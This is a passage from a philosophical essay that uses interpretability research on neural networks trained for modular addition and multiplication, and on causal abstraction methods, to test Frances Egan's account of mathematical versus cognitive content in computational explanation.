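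On the seven-number clock, for example, a neuron at frequency 1 that responds most strongly to 0 also responds to its neighbours, 6 and 1. At frequency 2, the neighbours of 0 are 3 and 4, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 also responds to those numbers, and 0 is the only number that both neurons respond to.

McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network adding modulo n uses m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

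m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ at 0.1 and ρ at one half, a modulus of 113 needs 4 frequencies, and a modulus of 11,300 needs only 8. In their experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and could usually replace the neurons' activations with simple waves without reducing accuracy.

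They compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can write in different ways. The Clock and the Pizza would then be two versions of one procedure. This account adds to earlier findings because it predicts how many frequencies a network will need. It also led them to compare composite moduli with prime ones. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

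But "approximate coset" adds less than it seems to. A wave is positive along a continuous stretch of its dial, so any neuron that follows a single wave and sets negative values to zero is active on a group of neighbours. The definition puts no useful limit on the size of the group. Much of the evidence for approximate cosets is therefore evidence that neurons follow single waves, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in most neurons of the 113-hour adder. The general procedure also leaves out what distinguishes the earlier algorithms. For example, it does not predict that a Pizza network with one dial will fail when the two hands are opposite.

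The extension to shuffles is less secure. McCracken and colleagues rely on the coset account and treat the matrix account as refuted, but Wu and colleagues found that each was partly right. McCracken and colleagues present the claim about other groups as a conjecture and have not tested the groups between modular addition and shuffles.

The Clock and the general procedure can both be true of the same network, so Egan has more than one candidate for the algorithm in her theory proper. She can accept both, because they describe the same causal organization at different levels of detail. The more detailed description adds mathematics about angles and waves, but no facts about anything in the world that the numbers might stand for.

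Researchers can't yet fully explain why training produces these solutions. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses every available frequency, but adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues can produce this change at will but don't know why it happens. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks that differed only in their random seed learned different representations, and different numbers of them. An explanation would have to mention the starting weights and the training procedure, as He and colleagues' work on competing frequencies does.

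### Are the descriptions literally true?

Kirchhoff argues that computational models aren't literally true because they contain idealizations. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he identifies three in Marr's filter. The formula treats the incoming light as smooth and free of noise, combines values over an infinite area, and assumes infinite precision. Neurons can't meet any of these conditions. He compares the filter to the ideal gas law, which assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another. Physicists use the law without believing this about real gases, and he thinks neuroscientists should treat the filter the same way.

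Egan replies that a theory can idealize and still be approximately true. She adds that Kirchhoff's argument would imply that there are no physical computers, since laptops are noisy too. Maley raises the same worry in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff denies that he is committed to that conclusion, but he maintains that a computer can't compute Marr's filter in the exact mathematical sense.

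In their exchange, Kirchhoff also objects that a system doesn't add merely because someone can interpret it as adding. Egan writes that "we can't somehow force the mathematics into the world" and asks what more adding could require than a causal organization that fits the interpretation.

The trained adders support each of them on a different point. Addition modulo 59 involves no infinite areas or smoothly varying light. It has 3,481 possible input pairs, and the network that Yip and colleagues studied gives the right answer for all of them. If a physical system can literally compute any function, this network computes addition modulo 59.

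Every cosine on the network's dials, except the one for the number 0, is irrational. Its decimals never end or repeat, so no computer can store it exactly as a decimal or binary fraction. Kirchhoff is therefore right that the network doesn't compute the formula exactly.

But the comparison with gases is misleading in one respect. Physicists can't switch off the forces between molecules to see how a real gas would behave without them. Nanda and colleagues did something like this to the 113-hour adder when they removed the activity that their description left out, and the network performed better. This gives a fairly precise meaning to Egan's claim that such descriptions are approximately true. Wu and colleagues proved that, for some networks, the differences between the description and the network hardly matter.

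However, a description needs to be more than approximately true of the outputs. The Clock formula fits the scores of Yip and colleagues' network better than the Pizza formula does, but the network computes them by averaging its inputs and doubling the angle. Egan can, and needs to, insist that a description also fit the causal steps. This stricter standard also helps her answer Kirchhoff's objection about interpretation, because a network can fail to meet it. About half of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained did not fit their proposed interpretation.

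Egan doesn't say how much noise a description can leave out and still be approximately true. The question arises for Li's network with coarse weights, because single-frequency formulas fit its neurons much worse than they fit the neurons of a full-precision network.

Kirchhoff could accept all of this, because his target is the brain and he says it matters little to him whether computers compute. Nobody can yet test a theory of vision by removing from a living brain everything the theory leaves out. Egan grants that the evidence is better for computers, but denies that this makes computing in a laptop a different kind of fact from computing in a brain.

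### Why an adding network can't settle the dispute about content

A label such as *edge* would not fill any of the gaps in these descriptions. Researchers need more mathematics, or more facts about noise and training. A realist about content, who thinks that what a state represents is part of the explanation, would also expect this result here, so it doesn't favor Egan's view that cognitive content is only a gloss.

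The adder's task is itself mathematical. If its states represent anything relevant to the task, they represent numbers, which are also their mathematical contents. A realist can therefore accept every formula in the description and add that the network's output really represents the number 37, perhaps because training adjusted the network to give correct sums.

A description of Marr's filter can leave out all mention of edges and keep the whole calculation, but a description of the adder that left out all mention of numbers would lose the calculation too. The gloss also has no everyday description to connect with the theory, because the capacity being explained is addition modulo 113.

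The mathematical and cognitive contents would differ if someone used the adder to run a night-shift rota for 113 employees. The cognitive content of the output 37 would then be the employee at that position on the list. The ecological component would include the fact that the rota returns to the first employee after the last, which is why clock addition gives the right person. Egan and the realist could disagree about whether the explanation also needs the claim that the output represents that employee.

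## Which mathematical function does a network compute?

Researchers have disagreed about how the trained adders work, but they all agree that the networks add. Yet these networks receive tokens, not numbers, and someone who assigned different numbers to the tokens could describe the same network as computing a different function. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) call computation indeterminate when a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and no fact settles which one it is actually computing. Such cases are a problem for Egan because she puts the function in the theory proper. If theorists have to choose the function to suit their purposes, the theory contains the kind of choice that led her to leave *edge* out.

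### One gate, two functions

Shagrir illustrates the problem with an electronic gate, S, that has two inputs and one output. Voltages below 5 volts count as low, and voltages from 5 to 10 volts count as high. The gate's behaviour fits two logical functions:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
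| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

If high means true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so S is an OR gate. If low means true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so S is an AND gate.

Shagrir then connects S to a mechanical arm in two ways. In the high-voltage arm, a sensor sends a high voltage when something presses on it, and the arm moves when the output of S is high, so pressure on either sensor moves it. In the low-voltage arm, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage and the arm moves when the output is low, so it moves only if something presses on both sensors. Shagrir thinks we would explain the high-voltage arm by saying that S computes OR, and the low-voltage arm by saying that the same gate computes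 AND.

Since the gate is the same, something outside it must make the difference. Shagrir says the difference comes from what the voltages represent. In one arm a high voltage represents pressure, and in the other a low voltage does. He agrees with Egan that computational theories don't mention such contents, which are cognitive contents in her terms. But he argues they determine which function the gate computes. If he is right, Egan must treat the computation itself as partly a gloss.

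### Egan's reply about voltages

In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the only differences between the two arms are causal. The sensors send different voltages, and the gate's own causal organization determines how it responds to each. These facts might support a representational gloss, but the gloss doesn't explain why an arm moves. Egan writes that once a theorist has specified how S behaves under different voltages, there is "nothing indeterminate about S's computational description".

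Egan is right about the movements, because an engineer with a wiring diagram and the table of voltages could predict every movement of both arms without knowing that any voltage represents pressure.

But S has the same table of voltages in both arms, so the table can't be what makes S an OR gate in one and an AND gate in the other. Only the wiring outside S differs. If that wiring determines which function S computes, two physically identical gates can compute different functions, and Egan has to give up her 1999 claim that physical duplicates are computational duplicates.

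The wiring may not determine which function is computed either, because, as Shagrir notes, the same problem arises for the whole system. The high-voltage arm moves if something presses on either sensor, so it stays still only if both sensors are free. The whole arm computes OR if "pressed" and "moving" count as true, but AND if "free" and "still" do. We prefer OR because we want to know what makes the arm move, and Egan usually treats choices that depend on such interests as part of the gloss.

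### A network that multiplies

The same problem arises for trained networks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers trained on different operations modulo 97. The networks trained to add used a few Fourier frequencies, but those trained to multiply seemed to use all of them about equally. This suggested that multiplication needs a different and less orderly method.

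In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Huu Danh Nguyen argues that the disorder came from the order in which researchers had listed the tokens. Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design as the 113-hour adder to multiply modulo 113, using 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs of numbers from 1 to 112. The network memorized these pairs within about 500 passes, then suddenly began to get new pairs right between 9,000 and 14,000 passes.

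Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, as with ordinary logarithms. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had already used this fact to work out the weights of a multiplying network by hand. Zero needs separate treatment because no power of 3 equals 0 modulo 113, and Nguyen left zero out.

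Nguyen then listed the tokens in order of their exponents and repeated the Fourier analysis on the same trained network:

| Measure | Ordinary order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 (96.9%) |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single frequency dominates. A neuron counted as tuned if one frequency made up more than 85 per cent of its response.

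Nguyen found similar patterns for ten primes between 59 and 113. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, although the result held for about 80 per cent of the random seeds used to train on 113. Nanda and colleagues removed the adder's key frequencies to see whether the network would fail. Nguyen didn't run this test, so the evidence for the algorithm is weaker.

The new order depends on a choice of base. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the same reordering to find a regular pattern in a learning system that isn't a neural network, and notes that several numbers can serve as the base. By convention, it takes the smallest, which for 113 is 3, but 47 others would work. With 27 as the base, Nguyen's key frequencies for exactly the same network would be 6, 24, 29 and 56 instead of 2, 8, 47 and 56.

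### Six tokens

No step in the network works out an exponent, although Nguyen's statement that the network reduces multiplication to addition suggests that it first converts numbers into exponents and then adds them. The embedding table gives each token its waves directly, and the later layers add angles. Whether those layers are multiplying numbers or adding exponents depends on what the tokens stand for.

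Nguyen doesn't discuss indeterminacy, and neither Shagrir nor Egan discusses this network. The following example and the argument built on it are not theirs. Take a device with six tokens, T0 to T5, that receives two tokens and returns one. Given T2 and T5, it returns T1. We can read the tokens in two ways:

| Token | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tn read as n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
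| Tn read as 3ⁿ modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If we read the first row's numbers, the device has added 2 and 5 modulo 6 and returned 1. If we read the second row's, it has multiplied 2 by 5 modulo 7 and returned 3. T2 and T5 happen to stand for the same numbers in both rows, but the answer stands for a different number in each. If the device adds correctly for all 36 pairs, it also multiplies correctly for all 36.

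No fact about the device's weights favours one reading over the other. Interventions can't distinguish them, because both readings predict the same token after every change. Egan's requirement that the mapping be fairly direct doesn't help much either. Reading Tn as n looks more direct only because of how we named the tokens. If we had named T1 "three" and T3 "six", multiplication would look more direct.

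Many other operations allow this kind of relabelling. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) relies on a theorem about finite abelian groups. These are finite sets with an operation that shares certain properties with addition, such as giving the same result in either order and allowing every step to be undone by another. The theorem implies that any such operation becomes addition on one or more clocks once we relabel the set's elements.

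### One computation with two descriptions?

Perhaps adding and multiplying are the same computation here. Two functions are isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling turns each into the other. AND and OR are isomorphic because exchanging true and false turns one into the other. The six-token device's two functions are also isomorphic, because relabelling each exponent as the corresponding power of 3 turns adding into multiplying. The philosopher Colin Klein's forthcoming paper on the subject is subtitled "Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy". Shagrir lists Klein among those who deny that the interpretation function belongs to a computational theory.

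Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, also removes the interpretation function but identifies a computation by its physical structure. For example, one gate gives 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts, and another gives 5 volts when either input is. We can tell the two gates apart by their voltages, but we can't tell which is the AND gate. Dewhurst thinks this difference is enough to identify the computations, and accepts that it leaves the logical functions undetermined.

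Egan would have to give up mathematical content under either answer. Shagrir points out that if computational theories don't distinguish OR from AND, then OR and AND are just as much a gloss as *edge* is. Dewhurst's answer would also make function-theoretic descriptions much less general. He counts a device that responds to three ranges of voltage as computationally different from one that responds to two, even if both add, and he admits it may turn out that no two physical systems count as equivalent. But Egan wants to say that Marr's filter could compute the same function in quite different physical systems.

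A better option for her is to keep the mathematics but describe only what the readings share. The six tokens form a cycle because starting from T0 and repeatedly combining with T1 leads through all the others and back to T0. This mathematical description is true whether the device adds or multiplies. But it doesn't assign a particular number to each token, or even distinguish T1 from T5, since the device's table would still be correct if we swapped T1 with T5 and T2 with T4. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares the problem of AND and OR to that of the two square roots of −1, which are different numbers but have the same structural relations.

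The shared description is enough to identify mistakes. If the device returned T3 for T2 and T5, it would be wrong on both readings. By contrast, choosing between *edge* and *edgedow* changes which states count as mistakes. In this respect, indeterminacy is less serious for mathematical content than for cognitive content.

However, the size of a mistake depends on the reading. When the right token is T1, T4 is a worse answer than T3 if the device is adding, because 4 is further from 1 than 3 is. If it is multiplying, T3 is worse, because T3 stands for 6 and T4 for 4, and 6 is further from the right answer, 3. In the theory of reaching, the size of an error in the difference vector helps explain how far the hand misses the cup. Egan could require the shared description to include distances, but she would then need to use the task to decide which relations to include.

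### Use, training and purpose

How the outputs are used might decide between the readings. Suppose a factory has six shifts, numbered 0 to 5, and uses the device to work out that five shifts after shift 2 comes shift 1. A shop uses an identical device to work out how many coins are left over when someone repacks five bags of two coins into bags of seven. When the device there returns T1, a dispenser releases three coins. We would naturally say that the device adds in the factory and multiplies in the shop.

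Fresco, Artiga and Wolf defend this kind of answer in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, arguing that when a system's physical properties don't settle what it computes, its function in the wider world can settle it. Egan could accept this without appealing to cognitive content, since the dispenser's release of three coins is a causal fact, and her ecological component already includes facts about the environment.

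But mathematical content would then depend on the environment. Egan could no longer say that a device computes the same function wherever it is, and moving Marr's filter from sight to hearing might change what it computes. Some uses would also fail to settle which function the device computes. If its output goes to a lock that opens only for T1, both readings explain equally well why the lock opens when it does.

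The training task doesn't seem to settle which function Nguyen's network computes, even though the network learned from a list of multiplication problems, because it received only tokens. A researcher who wanted to train a network to add modulo 112 could have named the tokens after their exponents and produced the same list. With the same starting weights and settings, training would have produced a network with identical weights.

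If the task still determines which function a network computes, it must do so through the researcher's intention or the program that generated the list of problems. Egan would then have to say that two identical networks with identical training data compute different functions because their data were prepared with different intentions or programs. This answer would help even less with brains, because nobody prepared a list of problems for evolution. Natural selection can't settle which reading is right either, since it depends on what an animal's brain makes it do, and both readings predict the same behaviour.

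The remaining option is that the theorist's purpose determines which function the network computes. Curtis-Trudel argues that a system has a unique computational identity only relative to a labelling scheme. Someone studying multiplication and someone studying addition can label Nguyen's tokens differently, and both descriptions can be correct. Shagrir suspects that views of this kind are not realist enough for Egan. Egan keeps *fly* out of the theory of the frog because the choice between *fly* and *food* depends on what the theorist wants to explain. If the choice between addition and multiplication also depends on that, she needs another reason to treat mathematical content differently from cognitive content.

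Egan's comparison with measurement suggests that two descriptions differ only by convention when a fixed rule converts one into the other. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is conventional in this way, but the temperature itself is not. A fixed rule also converts exponents into powers of 3, but no rule converts *fly* into *food*, since frogs eat other things too.

This answer probably requires Egan to give up the least. The structure common to the readings belongs to the theory, and the theorist chooses the numbers. Egan would have to concede that the assignment of particular numbers is part of the gloss, but she may not mind, since she sees little point in asking whether the structures in a computational theory really represent specific vectors. She would keep her claim that a mathematical description captures real causal organization.

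### Facchin's two objections

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that Egan applies a lower standard to mathematical content than to rival theories of content. She criticizes those theories for failing to give states definite contents in non-semantic terms. Mathematical content must meet the same demand because it belongs to the theory, unlike cognitive content, which belongs to the gloss.

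Facchin first argues that mathematical contents aren't determinate. Suppose a machine adds numbers from 1 to 9. We could instead take its states to stand for US presidents in order of office, so that the states we read as adding 7 and 9 to get 16 would take Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. Contents can be indeterminate even when the function isn't. A NOT gate turns true into false and false into true, and it computes the same function whichever of its two states stands for true. Facchin adds that connecting the gate to others doesn't make its contents determinate, because we can always swap true and false throughout the system.

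The 113-hour adder has the same problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* points out that we can renumber the tokens so that a neuron's frequency becomes 1. For a neuron at frequency 14, we multiply every token's number by 14 modulo 113. The tokens for 100, 50 and 37 then stand for 44, 22 and 66, and the network correctly adds 44 and 22 to get 66. It still computes addition modulo 113, but its states stand for different numbers.

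Facchin also doubts that mathematical content is naturalistic. If states represent numbers just because we can map them to numbers, they also represent presidents, since we can map them to presidents too. To exclude the presidents, Egan needs an account of what a system computes that doesn't already mention what it represents. Facchin argues that no existing account is adequate. Some accounts of computation presuppose representation, which makes the explanation circular. Accounts based only on mappings imply that every physical system computes something. Accounts based on mechanisms avoid that result but don't settle whether a system computes AND or OR.

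According to Shagrir, Egan answers in her 2025 book that deviant interpretations explain nothing. The role of mathematical content, she writes, is "to characterize the causal organization" behind the capacity the theorist wants to explain. This is a good answer to the presidents example, because that interpretation works only through the presidents' numbers and adds nothing to our understanding of the machine. But it doesn't help with the gate example, where OR explains one arm and AND explains the other. It doesn't help with the six tokens either, because addition and multiplication characterize the device's causal organization equally well.

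Facchin's second objection is that mathematical content sometimes can't explain what it is meant to explain. In the theory of reaching, a larger error in the difference vector leads to a larger miss, so the mathematics explains a pattern of failures. Facchin argues that no such correlation exists for adversarial examples. These include images altered so slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, that people see no difference, yet a neural network misclassifies them with high confidence. Researchers knew what kind of mathematical function these networks compute, but the errors surprised them. Several networks often misclassify the same image in the same way, even though their weights differ.

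Facchin thinks that researchers have to use cognitive content to explain these errors. He describes Andrew Ilyas and colleagues' proposal that the networks rely on image features that usually predict the right label but that a tiny alteration can make misleading. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone found that people did much better than chance when asked to guess which label a machine would give to altered images. They suggest that the networks don't distinguish between looking like a tiger, as a plush toy does, and appearing to be a real tiger.

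This objection is stronger against the claim that the function alone explains behaviour than against Egan's theory proper, which also includes the algorithm. Before anyone reverse-engineered the 113-hour adder, researchers could read all its weights but didn't know its method, and they were in a similar position with the image classifiers. Different weights also don't imply different functions, since adders with different key frequencies give the same sums. Two networks that misclassify the same image in the same way may compute similar functions, at least for images of that kind.

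The features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are patterns in images that correlate with labels, and Egan can put such correlations in the ecological component. Facchin doubts that this would help, because adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on different data. But two sets of photographs of cats and dogs could contain the same misleading correlations. He also objects that the researchers' definition depends on which images people find similar. People's judgments of similarity help explain why they call the network's answer a mistake, but the network would give the same answer whichever images they found similar.

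## Can internal parts be identified without content?

Disputes about which function a device computes start from a set of vehicles, such as the voltages of a gate or the tokens of a network. But in a brain or a trained network, scientists first have to work out which physical states to group together as vehicles. Mace and Roskies argue that scientists can't do this without assuming what the states represent, so content belongs in the theory proper after all.

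Mace and Roskies describe how neuroscientists look for vehicles. An experimenter chooses a variable, such as the onset of a cue or a feature of a stimulus, and looks for neural signals that vary with it. The experimenter provisionally treats the variable as the signal's content and proposes a computation that would use it. Further experiments then revise the content, the computation and the vehicle together. For example, a researcher might first take the vehicle to be a single cell's firing rate, and later the timing of its spikes or the activity of a population of cells. Since content guides every step, Mace and Roskies regard leaving it out of the theory as "just a verbal maneuver". They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles too or a realist about content.

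Egan replies that the experimenter's variables are "objective determinants of content" and not content itself. Suppose a cell fires fastest when a monkey looks at a vertical bar on a screen. The correlation between the bar's tilt and the cell's firing is a fact about the monkey and the screen, and Egan counts such relations as an essential part of the theory. The claim that the cell represents a vertical bar, rather than a vertical strip of light on the retina, goes beyond the correlation and, on her view, depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain.

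She also points out that a provisional label can help a researcher find a vehicle without being part of the finished theory. But the point about correlations is a stronger reply to the objection, because an experimenter who measured the tilt could run the same analysis and find the same cell without saying that the cell represented anything.

### Where the finished theory is available

Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe what a piece of neural tissue does in purely causal terms. Nobody has such a theory of a brain, but researchers have something close to one for the network that adds modulo 113.

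The search for the adder's vehicles depended on an interpretation, because its waves show up only when the tokens are in numerical order, just as the multiplying network's waves show up only in the order of exponents. But this interpretation was mathematical, and Egan already includes mathematical content in the theory. Nobody had to suppose that the tokens stood for hours. A researcher can now find the space that the ten directions span from the output weights alone, and can confirm that the network depends on it by removing it. This fits Egan's view that a finished description need not depend on how it was discovered.

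The adder is an easy case for Egan because its task involves only numbers, and it leaves a harder version of the objection unanswered. Her reply assumes that the causal facts pick out the vehicles once the work is finished. If those facts allow many ways of dividing a network into parts, we need something else to choose between them, and that could be content. To find out how many divisions they allow, we need to define exactly when a division fits.

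### When a network implements an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer one. They begin with a high-level model, which is an algorithm written as a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. The low-level model is the network, whose variables are its activations. One mapping, τ, translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω translates, the two models must satisfy

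τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L_i is the network after the intervention, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. We must get the same values whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore divides the network's neurons into separate groups, one for each variable, though some neurons may be left over. A rule then determines each variable's value from its own group. In Egan's terms, this rule combines a realization function, which sorts patterns of activation into vehicles, with an interpretation function, which assigns each vehicle a value.

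### The same-or-different circuit

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for a pair of circles and a pair of stars, because the objects in each pair match. It is also yes for a circle with a star and a moon with a square, because the objects in each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

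A simple algorithm for the task has three variables. B1 is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they differ, and B2 is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer, C, is 1 if B1 equals B2.

The researchers also built a small network by hand. Suppose its four inputs, x1 to x4, each code an object as 0 or 1. In the first hidden layer, two neurons compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1) for the first pair of inputs, and two more do the same for x3 and x4. Both of a pair's neurons output 0 if its inputs match, while one outputs 1 and the other 0 if they differ. Let d1 be the sum of the first pair's two neuron outputs and d2 the sum of the second pair's.

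The second hidden layer computes max(0, d1 − d2), max(0, d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output neuron adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and replaces a negative result with 0. (The last two weights have to be negative, or the network would answer wrongly when both pairs differ.)

| First pair | Second pair | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | yes |
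| match | differ | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 0 | yes |

B1 corresponds to the first pair's two neurons and is 1 when their activations are equal. B2 corresponds to the second pair's two neurons in the same way. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

One can test this mapping on an input in which the first pair differ and the second pair match, so that the answer is no. Overwriting the second pair's two neurons with their values from a run in which the second pair differ lowers the output from 0.01 to 0 and changes the answer to yes. The algorithm predicts this, because B1 and B2 are now both 0.

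The test does not depend on whether the inputs stand for shapes, faces or numbers. Geiger and colleagues do say that B2 represents sameness, but they derive this content from the variable's causal role and from assumptions about what the inputs and outputs represent. They identify the vehicle before its content, the reverse of the order Mace and Roskies describe.

### Why researchers rotate the activations

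Training seldom gives each variable its own neurons. When researchers trained a network on Premack's task, they could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations along new axes.

A small example shows why this helps. Let s be 1 if the items in the first pair match and −1 if they differ, and let t do the same for the second pair. Suppose one neuron's activation is s + t and another's is s − t. When both pairs match, the activations are (2, 0). When only the first pair matches, they are (0, 2). Suppose we want to change t but not s, starting from (2, 0). If we overwrite only the first neuron with its value from the second case, we get (0, 0), a state that no input produces. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, only s varies along one axis and only t along the other. Overwriting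 the position along the t axis then turns (2, 0) into (0, 2).

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, a method for learning the rotation. A researcher chooses a layer of the network and the number of dimensions for each variable. A training program then adjusts the rotation until overwriting those dimensions changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

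The vehicles this method finds are directions, like those in the 113-hour adder. But a rotation is only one way to redescribe a set of activations. We could also stretch the space, bend it, or scramble it so that neighbouring points end up far apart. Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation does not specify which redescriptions are permitted, so what counts as implementing an algorithm depends on which ones we allow.

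### A mapping for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we permit every reversible redescription, almost any network implements any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
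3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations in a layer always identify the input the network received. A mapping can therefore give every ordinary state its own number along each new axis, so a single axis is enough to recover the input and the value of any variable in the algorithm. An intervention combines values from different runs, and many of these combinations never occur in ordinary runs. The mapping can send each such combination to any unused state of the network, including one that produces the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

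Whoever builds this mapping must first work out what the algorithm would do after every intervention. The mapping for Egan's wall has the same defect, but it makes no predictions about interventions, while this one correctly predicts the result of every intervention in the algorithm. So correct predictions about interventions are not enough to show that a network implements an algorithm.

The researchers then tested whether a training program could find such mappings. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on a version of Premack's task, and measured how often its answer after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. With rotations, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a flexible non-linear mapping, itself a neural network, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex mappings also produced matches more than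 80 per cent of the time on an untrained network with random weights.

The result was more extreme in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm 100 per cent of the time on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task and don't even satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the ability was coming from the mapping.

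The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but training did not always find one. For Premack's task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then does everything else in one step. The match stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. When they fitted the non-linear mapping to only 1,000 examples, it matched more than 99 per cent of those examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55 per cent.

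These results are a problem for both sides of the dispute about vehicles. If a search for a presumed variable can succeed in a random network, a signal that tracks the variable and has the right effects may still not be a vehicle. Presuming a content can therefore guide researchers' search for a vehicle, but it can't confirm that they have found one. Egan can't rely on causal organization alone to pick out the vehicles, so she needs to restrict the mappings without bringing cognitive content into the theory.

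### Linear mappings

The most common restriction allows only linear mappings, such as rotations and stretches, in which each new axis is a weighted sum of the old ones. This restriction concerns only the geometry of the activations, so it would leave Egan's division between theory and gloss intact. It also has a causal rationale, because most layers in a network begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs and can easily use information in this form.

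But some networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes which symbol appeared and its size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. A strictly linear search would miss variables of this kind.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also find parts that aren't there. Its thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model that produces grammatical English. The neuron records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the model, another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A mapping can define a new axis halfway between the two. Changing a sentence's position along that axis to reflect a different gender also changes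 its position along the direction that controls the verb. The model then appears to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

The researchers call such a part a parasite feature. They prove that a linear mapping can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and the groups are compact enough relative to the model's distance from switching outputs. They found the gender feature in a real language model without adding any neuron. They also found a more plausible parasite in Llama 3.1 8B, which can add two-digit numbers. The proposed variable records whether to carry a one. For 27 plus 64, switching it off should change the answer from 91 to 81, and a linear mapping could produce such changes. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that mapping used, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8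 per cent.

### Parts that the network uses

That removal test suggests another restriction, counting only parts that the network uses. The ten directions in the 113-hour adder pass, since the adder does worse than guessing without them. The test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues note. They had first identified the parasites by their geometry. For the parasites, the direction that separates the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changes the output. The two directions line up for a feature the model does use, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

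This is one way to explain how some mappings could be more natural than others. Philosophers have appealed to naturalness to block trivial implementations, and Egan's requirement that a mapping be fairly direct is a similar constraint. Geiger and colleagues give an example where naturalness seems to be needed. A circuit computes the answer to Premack's task in a single step from all four objects, and separately records whether the first pair match but never uses that record. A mapping can recover whether the second pair match by comparing the record with the answer, and so map the circuit onto the three-variable algorithm. But setting B1 then requires rewiring part of the circuit, not just changing a value.

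They are inclined to say that this circuit implements the algorithm, because the mapping gives us full control over it, but they doubt that the algorithm explains it well. A restriction to parts the system uses would exclude the mapping without mentioning content. Egan could adopt this restriction as it stands.

But the account of parasites depends partly on content. The researchers reject the gender feature partly because gender and verb number are conceptually unrelated, which is a judgement about what the directions track. Egan could restate it as a claim about correlations in English text. In the carrying example, the concepts are related, so the researchers had to rely on geometry and removal.

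### Prior facts about content

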